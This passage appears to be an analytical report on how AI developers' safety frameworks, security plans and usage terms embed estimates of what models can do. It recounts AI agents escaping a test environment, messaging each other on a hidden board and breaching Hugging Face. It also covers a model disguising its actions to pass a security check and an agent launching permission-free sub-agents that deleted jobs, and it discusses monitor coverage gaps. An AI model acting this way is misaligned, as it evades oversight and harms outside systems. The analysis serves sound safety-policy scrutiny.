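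A single run also can't establish a success rate, which is needed to calculate a time horizon. Choi cites METR's finding that horizons double roughly every seven months but gives no horizon for GPT-5.3-Codex. On that trend, METR's 50% estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November would have grown to about three and a half hours by February, though this projection could be quite inaccurate. Even an accurate figure would not be directly comparable with the 25 hours.

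The statements about long work differ in more than length:

| Evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex | Kind of work | Reported scale | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks, system card | Attacks in several stages | At least one success in 16 trials | An abstract goal |
| US government tests, system card | Difficult cyber tasks, including finding flaws | Tens of hours, 50 million tokens or more | Not specified |
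| Launch announcement | Building two games | Millions of tokens | Generic follow-up prompts |
| Choi | Building a design tool | About 25 hours, 13 million tokens | Detailed written specification |

The government's tests are better evidence about long-range autonomy, as OpenAI defines it, than the 25-hour run, because they involved hacking and used almost four times as many tokens. OpenAI published the result of those tests in the same card in which it reported having no evidence of long-range autonomy.

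### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

Within days of the model's release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued that the model had triggered the High cyber level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and a violation could cost millions of dollars.

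The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This second argument is hard to answer because OpenAI published its clarification in that model's system card, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which rule it meant to follow.

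OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The spokesperson said this conclusion was based on proxy tests and confirmed by the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it first. He wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

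California's Attorney General enforces the law. In February, a representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Do the statements conflict?

The spokesperson's sentence and Choi's article appeared less than two weeks apart and are about the same model, but they concern different tasks. The spokesperson was referring to carrying out something like a cyberattack with nobody directing it, while Choi's article is about writing software to a detailed plan. The two conflict only if one assumes that a model able to stay on course through a day of programming to a plan could also do so through a long attack.

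Both jobs require the model to keep a distant goal in view, track what it has tried, notice failures and recover from them. OpenAI drew a similar connection when it used TerminalBench, which consists largely of ordinary computer tasks, as a proxy for long-range autonomy. If a weak result on such tasks is evidence that a model lacks autonomy, a strong result must be some evidence that it has it. The human-written specification is also a weaker objection than it seems. Choi's opening prompt asked the model to produce a plan with milestones from the specification, so the model could do at least some of the planning.

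But Choi's tests showed the model after each milestone whether its work was sound, and it could take its time fixing mistakes. An intruder in a defended network gets much less feedback, and one step that defenders notice may end the attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, and one of them tested this by locking the model out for a time after too many alerts. OpenAI's definition also covers attacks that require deceiving people, and building a design tool gives no evidence about whether a model can do that.

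Irregular's results show that skill at long coding jobs does not guarantee skill at long attacks. The bridging assumption that one carries over to the other holds only as a tendency, so the 25-hour run is a reason to examine the model's autonomy more closely but does not contradict the system card.

OpenAI's rating of the model's hacking also bears on the disputed ability, long-range autonomy. This means carrying out a long sequence of actions sufficient for a threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from start to finish at the High level. If such automation requires long-range autonomy, the model must be at least as likely to have long-range autonomy as to be able to automate a whole operation. OpenAI could not then treat long-range autonomy as ruled out while leaving open whether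 the model can automate an operation.

OpenAI could answer that a model can be High in cybersecurity without having long-range autonomy. A person might choose the target, start the operation and correct the model's course while the model automates everything in between, and some operations are short. Such a model is possible, but GPT-5.3-Codex's test results make it hard to be confident that it was one. It worked from abstract goals in the simulated networks and made progress for tens of hours in the government's tests.

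Read literally, the spokesperson's statement is consistent with all of this, because a model can have an ability that it "did not demonstrate" in tests. But OpenAI's decision to use the model widely inside the company without the High-standard safeguards required a stronger claim, that either the model was unlikely to have long-range autonomy or OpenAI's existing precautions were good enough if it did. OpenAI had some grounds for the first assumption, including Irregular's results and its experts' judgment. Had it applied the standard it used for hacking, it would have treated the model as having long-range autonomy until it could rule that out.

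### A more persistent model

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with a different, unreleased model that the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing deployment evaluations had missed. In one case, it had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but it got around the restrictions of its test environment and published them. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check that had blocked it.

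OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop the session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

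These events support both sides of the February dispute. They are close to what the framework's risk column describes, in which a persistent model gets past technical restrictions. OpenAI's evaluations had not predicted them, which makes it harder to trust a conclusion of "no evidence of autonomy" based on proxies.

On the other hand, OpenAI reported that previous models would stop and return to the user when they met such restrictions. If that includes GPT-5.3-Codex, the judgment that it was not yet dangerous in this way looks more reasonable in hindsight. But a model that tends to stop may still be able to continue. In the simulated networks, where its task was to break in, GPT-5.3-Codex kept looking for another way around after testers closed the first one.

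### The promised rewrite

OpenAI's promised clarification of the rule became part of a larger revision. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework and would revise the document to cover training as well as deployment. The announcement followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the company's first warning about Astra's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the revision as a rewrite of the company's main security document that was already under way.

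The announcement does not mention long-range autonomy, but its new practices apply whether or not anyone has found that ability in a model. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The February monitoring had no comparable requirement. Monitoring now depends on a model's general level of ability and its access to tools, which is closer to the critics' reading of the old rule than to OpenAI's.

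OpenAI reasoned similarly when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September. It wrote that a model with advanced hacking ability could cause harm by itself if misaligned, and that this risk applied to internal development as well as to release. It did not make the risk depend on a separate finding of long-range autonomy. Critical models face stricter rules than High ones, so OpenAI's reasoning about Astra doesn't settle what the 2025 rule meant for GPT-5.3-Codex.

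OpenAI had not yet updated the formal text. In September it was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra, so the definition of long-range autonomy and the disputed table remained in force seven months after OpenAI had called the wording ambiguous. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new safety practices in training. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

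Since May, OpenAI has named a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as the one that fulfils California's law. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. It deals with autonomy under loss of control. A model in the second of three tiers performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can also reliably evade detection. One example is a model that "reliably completes complex end-to-end software projects".

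GPT-5.3-Codex's design tool would be relevant evidence for that example, but one imperfect result cannot show that the model is reliable, and the run did not test evasion. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially, so it could again end up clarifying a rule about autonomy after a model has made it unclear how the rule applies.

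## What security measures assume about a model

A developer's security plan contains at least three assumptions about what AI can do. The first is how much harm a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, which determines how much protection is worth paying for. The second is how skilled the likely thieves are, which increasingly depends on how much AI helps them hack. The third is what the model could do from inside the company's own systems, where it runs code and uses tools every day.

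A developer can get one of these estimates wrong and the others right. OpenAI got the last one wrong in July 2026, although it had already rated one of the models involved as High in cybersecurity.

### Weights and RAND's security levels

Google DeepMind points out that someone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. Astra's high refusal rate would therefore offer little protection after a theft, so a security engineer should plan for what the model can do when it never refuses.

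Eleven of the twelve companies that METR compared promise to protect their model weights. Two of the eleven, Cohere and NVIDIA, set no capability thresholds, so it is harder to tell when they would give a more capable model better protection.

The usual scale for this protection comes from RAND, an American research organization, which ranks security by the attackers it should stop. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 covers most of the top-priority operations of the best of those agencies. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's February announcement, RAND considers robust protection against state-level attackers "currently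 not possible" and thinks achieving it will require help from the national security community.

The labels are easy to misread. Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals but not its list of concrete measures, so its "level 3" may involve different controls from RAND's. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a separate standard, despite the shared number. It combines protections against misuse and theft but does not aim to protect against more sophisticated insiders.

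| Developer | What the model can do | Security that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 planned |
| Anthropic | Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3 planned, roughly RAND level 4 recommended |
| Anthropic | Automate AI research | Security research and full logging planned, roughly RAND level 4 recommended |
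| Google DeepMind | Add to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Level 2+ recommended |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerate AI progress | Level 3 recommended |
| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Level 4 recommended |
| OpenAI | Reach High in a tracked category | "Appropriate security controls" during development |
| OpenAI | Reach Critical in a tracked category | Controls and safeguards at a Critical standard before development continues |

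Few of these entries are firm commitments. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Google DeepMind addresses its security levels to the whole field, and may accept less security if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI uses its own High and Critical standards instead of RAND's numbered levels, and its threshold definitions don't exclude any class of attacker.

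### Whether the levels fit the models

Google DeepMind gives a reason for each level. It recommends level 2+, a strengthened version of RAND's level 2, for models that could help with weapons, because the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and Google DeepMind thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal it. It recommends the same level for models that greatly assist cyberattacks. States might want those models, but Google DeepMind expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm, and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

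These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If a model gives people substantial help with high-impact attacks, groups that were too weak to steal weights may become strong enough. Google can be right about both only if AI help isn't enough to breach a company as well defended as Google, or if safeguards keep thieves from getting that help. Google mentions neither condition in its rationale for the weapons threshold.

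Anthropic is more explicit about attackers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic warns that models are improving faster than defences, so well-motivated attackers are getting harder to stop. The company also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the easier ways to use a model's abilities without safeguards.

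Anthropic's rules are less clear about how a model's hacking ability should affect the protection of its weights. Its evaluators found that Mythos 5 was a meaningful leap in offensive hacking, so the company held the model back from general release. It later released the same weights under the name Fable 5, with broader filters. Anthropic treated unguarded access to those weights as dangerous, yet its policy sets no level of hacking ability at which weights need stronger protection against theft. ASL-3 may be strong enough anyway, but the policy contains no argument that it is.

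OpenAI guards a model partly according to its hacking ability. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might reach its Critical threshold, it said it was adding encryption and other protections for the weights and restricting network access. Strong hacking ability can therefore lead to the strictest security standard at OpenAI, level 2+ at Google DeepMind, and no particular level at Anthropic. This comparison is a little unfair to Google, because OpenAI's Critical threshold is much harder to reach than Google's threshold for cyberattacks.

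### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, the standard described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). On 14 May, before the release, it narrowed the standard by amending a footnote. Until then, the only insiders ASL-3 explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

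A company may still defend against attackers it leaves out of scope, but it hasn't promised to stop them. The attackers still in scope included criminal gangs, terrorists, ordinary employees and corporate spies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an outside critique, argues that corporate spies must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which would make the remaining promise very hard to keep.

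Anthropic justified the change by pointing to its models' capabilities. For chemical and biological weapons, it was worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak that works on every request was more likely than theft to make that possible. It therefore expected the few employees who could steal the model to add little risk. For AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

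The argument about weapons has a gap, because one insider who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic could reply that this is less likely than a jailbreak. But neither of its reasons applies to hacking, where a single group might do severe damage with such a model without sharing the model with anyone. This omission mattered less for Claude Opus 4 than it does for Mythos 5.

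The exclusion was still in place in August 2026, and by then Anthropic acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states using new kinds of attack. This inability is a more honest basis for the exclusion than the 2025 one, which weakens as models become more capable. It also means the scope of ASL-3 is no longer good evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks a theft would be.

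In its current policy, by contrast, Anthropic recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research be able to restrain malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for concerning behavior by insiders, including AI systems.

### The model as an insider

Google DeepMind also notes that security measures protect against a model stealing its own weights, though RAND did not design its security levels for that case. A model inside the company doesn't have to break in, so preventing theft depends largely on how closely staff watch the model.

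Anthropic's August report describes one monitor that checked every response of a certain kind from the company's common agent systems, and another that sampled 0.2% of some other internal traffic involving tools. If the sampling is random, the second monitor has a 1-in-500 chance of catching a single harmful action and an 86% chance of catching at least one of 1,000. Sampling so lightly makes sense only if the model would need many steps to do serious harm, or if staff could repair the damage afterwards.

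In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. None of this activity was monitored, and staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm that.

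Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". It seems to have given more weight to the incidents than to the arguments, which is reasonable when the incidents call the arguments' assumptions into question.

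### Two estimates inside OpenAI

During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the test was meant to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability, so staff had switched off the production safeguards. They ran it in what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment". The evaluators were therefore allowing for models that were very good at hacking, but the test's safety depended on those models being unable to escape the environment.

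Both estimates could have been right if escaping was much harder than the test itself. But the test contained 898 tasks, and assuming one independent attempt per task, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape on each gives a 59% chance of at least one escape. OpenAI also wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", referring to results from simulated attacks. The wording suggests that people at the company had not been sure those results would hold outside simulations.

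Some OpenAI staff already had evidence that the isolation was failing. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
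| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced a security alert to agents using the message board, and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Security team | Opened an incident after an outage and made repairs, after which evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | Investigated a new alert and found that OpenAI's own agents were responsible |

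By the end of June, at least two groups had seen agents doing things that the isolation was supposed to prevent. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. The repairs happened to wipe the board, but the agents built another within days. The security team apparently treated the episode as a fault in one service. If the leaders had known about the events of May and June, they might also have revised their estimate of what the models could do and reconsidered the decision to resume testing.

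OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and in the full technical report that they "could have". The two versions don't conflict, but only "should" admits a mistake. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, points out the difference and objects that staff who see models messaging each other or reaching the internet can't dismiss it.

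The company's monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, might have made up for the poor communication, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated them on frontier training runs and internal use of its best models. It considered this work the riskiest because it gave strong models access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. An isolated test looks safer by that standard, but only if the model can't break out of the isolation.

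According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less forgiving, calling close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

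OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the monitors available in early July might have done worse.

OpenAI's rules may also have made the underestimate easier to miss. Its Preparedness Framework requires most safeguards for a High model before deployment, and requires them during development only for a Critical model. A research model not meant for release can therefore go through development without many of the framework's checks unless it is rated Critical.

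### Astra's rating and the pause

OpenAI acted much faster on its next estimate. It concluded that Astra, which had no part in the July incident, might be Critical, and announced this the next day. When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

The July research model therefore never received that designation, although it had helped break into a real company without anyone directing it to. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not one of the hardened targets that the Critical definition requires, or that one break-in was too little evidence. Still, the episode looks close enough to the definition that a public explanation from OpenAI would help.

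After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and was still delaying some smaller experimental runs in September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its models over hacking concerns. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause.

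Even then, accounts of Astra's rating differed. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Forlini, reporting on a briefing that day, wrote that OpenAI had determined that the model presented a Critical risk, and introduced a quotation from Pachocki by saying that Astra had met the threshold. Forlini's report thus gave the September conclusion two weeks early. Pachocki may have gone further than the written announcement, or Forlini may have left out the qualification.

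OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot by task. Simple detectors check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power. The Next Web called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. Even so, a team that decides its model is too weak to need monitoring now saves a substantial amount of money.

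Other developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models without cyber safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had internet access because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The mistaken assumption in these cases was about the environment, since the models didn't have to escape from anything. According to Axios, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

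The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, gave the models internet access on purpose. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs they took a total of 19 actions against real targets on their own initiative. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These results show what the models tended to do once online, but provide no evidence about whether they could have escaped a sealed environment.

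### Could OpenAI have known?

OpenAI could reply that it ran the evaluation because it did not know what the models could do, and that critics are blaming it for not knowing the result in advance. Refusals and filters would have hidden the ability that staff wanted to measure, and the company says it had tested and validated the isolation beforehand.

This is a fair defence of what OpenAI believed in early May. But not knowing how strong a model is should lead to tighter containment, just as it led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to the test environment, it would have assumed the models might escape until it had good evidence they could not.

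The need for an accurate measurement also doesn't explain the missing monitors. Unlike a filter that blocks attacks, a monitor that only watches doesn't change the score. OpenAI later ran some tests of Astra with safeguards in observation-only mode to measure the model's behavior without interfering. A model that knew about the monitors might act differently, but OpenAI had already accepted that risk in the training runs it monitored.

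The reply is weaker after late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and weaker still after 27 June, when on-call staff investigated the problem and let the test continue. Those signs justified monitoring or pausing the evaluation, but they did not show that the models could break into another company. OpenAI can fairly say that it could not have known that in advance.

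## Usage rules, disclaimers and advertised reliability

A lawyer who understates a model's abilities in the terms of service risks very little, since customers rarely sue over a product that works better than the contract led them to expect. Sales staff have an incentive to overstate those abilities. Both are estimating how reliably the model works, while a security engineer needs to estimate the most it can do, because underestimating that may let the model break into another company.

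### Estimates inside rules and warnings

The plainest estimates of a model's reliability are developers' warnings about errors. xAI asks users not to treat its model's output as the "sole source of truth or factual information", according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*, and OpenAI uses the same language. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always be accurate. These warnings are consistent with almost any level of reliability, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time still makes errors, as does one that is right half the time. The "sole source" wording even allows people to rely on the model, as long as they have a second source.

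The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include medicine, law, insurance, employment and critical infrastructure, and the rule applies to any step that materially affects a person's rights or safety. The requirement makes sense if the model makes errors more often than the people affected should have to accept, and if reviewers catch enough of them.

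Whether the second condition is met depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a model gets 5% of insurance decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors lowers the rate to 1%, but one who approves nearly everything and catches 10% lowers it only to 4.5%.

Bans on unlicensed advice are harder to interpret because the law generally forbids practising medicine without a licence, however good the advice is. OpenAI could therefore ban unlicensed medical advice even if it believed its models outperformed most doctors, so the ban alone does not imply a limit on how reliable the models are.

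### OpenAI's health advice

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* had a broader rule on such advice. It prohibited using OpenAI's services to give personal medical, legal or similar advice that only a licensed professional may give, unless such a professional was suitably involved. After OpenAI revised its policies in October 2025, many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. But the law firm Baker Donelson advised that the tools would work as before and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability.

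The confusion over using ChatGPT for medical advice was understandable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made clear that ChatGPT was now a place to get medical advice, according to Tom's Guide. In January 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot, but told them it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

OpenAI announced the current, narrower wording on 21 October 2026. It forbids building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence to give, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids customers to imply that the AI holds professional credentials. Asking ChatGPT about one's own rash no longer comes close to breaking the rule.

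OpenAI's current rules and its health product pass the consistency test because a single success rate makes both reasonable. If ChatGPT answered 95% of a certain kind of medical question correctly, it would be reliable enough to help a patient prepare for an appointment, where a doctor may correct a mistake, but far too unreliable to change prescriptions by itself.

A start-up might still complain of unequal treatment. If it uses OpenAI's model to advise patients about their own test results, it may need to involve a doctor, while OpenAI answers similar questions in ChatGPT without one. OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT gives information, not licensed advice, but the difference is small when the answer draws on a patient's own records.

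Whether this difference is a conflict depends on why OpenAI has the rule. There is no conflict if the reason is licensing law, but if OpenAI thinks unsupervised answers are too unreliable, the same reason applies to its own product. OpenAI lists the rule under the heading "Protect people" and cites everyone's right to safety, which suggests that reliability is at least part of the reason.

### Microsoft's two descriptions of Copilot

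Microsoft went much further in its terms for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant. In the terms that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. This wording was still there in April 2026, after users had found it and shared it on social media.

Microsoft described its workplace products very differently. On an earnings call in January 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the accuracy of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRound. In October, Microsoft (2026) renamed a component of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, and promoted the component as a way to build "more capable, reliable agents".

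Microsoft initially had a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Its consumer terms allow only personal use and exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app or service states otherwise. Nadella and the lawyers were therefore describing different products, which may have different tools, data and error rates. Their statements conflict only if the two products are about equally reliable.

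That answer has become weaker as the products have merged. On 25 September 2026, Microsoft presented an app that combines the consumer and workplace versions, as *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) describes. The 2025 consumer terms cover the service at copilot.com. By November, that address opened a sign-in page where Microsoft linked to its workplace tools and promised AI chat that "works across your day". In December, Microsoft began offering Copilot to businesses without a Microsoft 365 subscription, according to *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365 subscription* (Hale, 2026).

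Microsoft also clarified which versions of Copilot its general consumer agreement covers, a change its *Updates* lists as effective from 30 September. Customers need to know this to tell which of Microsoft's warnings apply.

Microsoft has since said that the entertainment sentence is outdated. ITPro quotes a spokesperson who called it "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing, and who said that it no longer reflected how people used Copilot and would change in the next update.

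As an estimate of reliability, however, the disclaimer is compatible with the advertising. "Don't rely on it for important advice" and "more reliable agents" could both be true of a product that gets nine answers in ten right. The spokesperson said that people's use of Copilot had changed, but did not say that Copilot had become dependable enough for important advice.

### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

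Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon, now called the US Department of War, wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It objected to surveillance mainly on grounds of rights, but its argument against the weapons was about capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons.

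Anthropic nevertheless had a "strong preference" to continue serving the Defense Department with its two safeguards in place, according to TechRadar. The military was already using Claude for classified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were preparing in September to move all of that work to other suppliers by October.

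This pair passes the test more easily than the other two. Helping an analyst with classified documents is a different task from choosing targets alone, and someone usually has time to notice a mistake in the first. Amodei was also unusually specific about the limits of his claim. He referred to current systems, described partially autonomous weapons as vital, and allowed that fully autonomous ones may prove critical later. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, which would make little sense if it thought the weakness was permanent.

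The distinction between partial and full autonomy is too weak to support the argument. If an officer has a few seconds to review and approve each of several hundred suggested targets, the review will catch few errors, and the system is close to fully autonomous in practice. Anthropic's doubts about reliability would then apply to a weapon that it seems willing to support. OpenAI has a similar problem, because its current policy requires national security customers to preserve human judgment over decisions such as the use of force.

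The department's public reply was mostly about who should decide. Emil Michael, the undersecretary, called Amodei a liar and accused him of wanting to control the military personally. Amodei said the department was contradicting itself by threatening both to label Anthropic a security risk and to treat Claude as essential to national security.

Those two labels do not really conflict, because relying on an essential product is a security risk if its supplier may withhold it. Excluding a supplier while insisting on its product is harder to justify. The department chose to exclude Anthropic, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

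### Are terms of service estimates at all?

A company's lawyers could object that this analysis misreads their work, because they write terms to settle who pays when something goes wrong and would put the same warning on a good model as on a bad one. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a means of shifting liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted there, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their doctor or lawyer.

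Microsoft's terms are good evidence for this view. ITPro found that versions going back to 2023 described the service as being for entertainment. Language models improved greatly over the next two and a half years, but the warning stayed much the same, so it can't have been based on careful measurement of any model.

The defence is right about many clauses. When Microsoft requires users to cover its losses from claims over their use of Copilot, it isn't describing what Copilot can do. But "it can make mistakes" is a factual statement, and it helps to shift responsibility because it gives users a reason to protect themselves. In Baker Donelson's account of the 2025 revision, for example, OpenAI was trying to limit its liability partly by highlighting that the output might be wrong.

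The defence is weakest when a company designs a product for the use it warns against. Microsoft calls Copilot entertainment in the same document that contains its rules for shopping through Copilot and letting it carry out tasks for users. Microsoft makes the user "solely responsible" for the results of those tasks, and describes Copilot as the reader's "personal AI companion". Someone who buys a washing machine through Copilot is using a feature Microsoft built, and not for entertainment.

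ChatGPT Health raises a subtler version of the same problem. OpenAI's warning is better than Microsoft's because it specifies diagnosis and treatment as uses to avoid. Yet a company that invites people to connect their medical records must expect some of them to act on the answers. A patient who asks what an abnormal blood test means may not notice when the answer moves from explaining the result to diagnosing a condition.

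Ladder manufacturers can warn against foreseeable misuse without being accused of contradicting their advertisements, because a ladder remains useful to a customer who obeys every warning on it. But a customer who obeyed Microsoft's warning to the letter would have to give up most of the uses Microsoft offers Copilot for. ChatGPT Health falls between these cases, since a patient can follow OpenAI's warning and still use the product to prepare questions for a doctor.

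### How often models guess

Outside tests support the cautious tone of the terms. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions from fields that include law and health. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

Other leading models guessed less. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, Artificial Analysis (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

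The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false, because the calculation leaves out every question that the model gets right. The share of false answers depends on how much the model knows as well as on how often it guesses, as three invented models show:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
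| Correct answers to 1,000 questions | 700 | 500 | 950 |
| Guessing rate on the remaining questions | 59% | 4% | 59% |
| False answers | 177 | 20 | about 30 |
| Share of its answers that are false | 20% | 4% | 3% |

Model A can answer more questions correctly than model B but gives almost nine times as many false answers. Model C has the same guessing rate as A, yet its answers are slightly more trustworthy than B's because it seldom lacks the right answer. A lawyer who checks every citation might prefer A to B, while a patient who can't check would be safer with B.

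These tests measure a model's stored knowledge, so a product that searches for sources before answering may do better. But the rates for Astra and Argon differ by a factor of about 15, and a warning that output "may not always be accurate" applies to both. Developers could make their warnings more useful by stating the guessing rate and the share of answers that are false, for the version and settings that customers get.

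### Deceptive claims and vague praise

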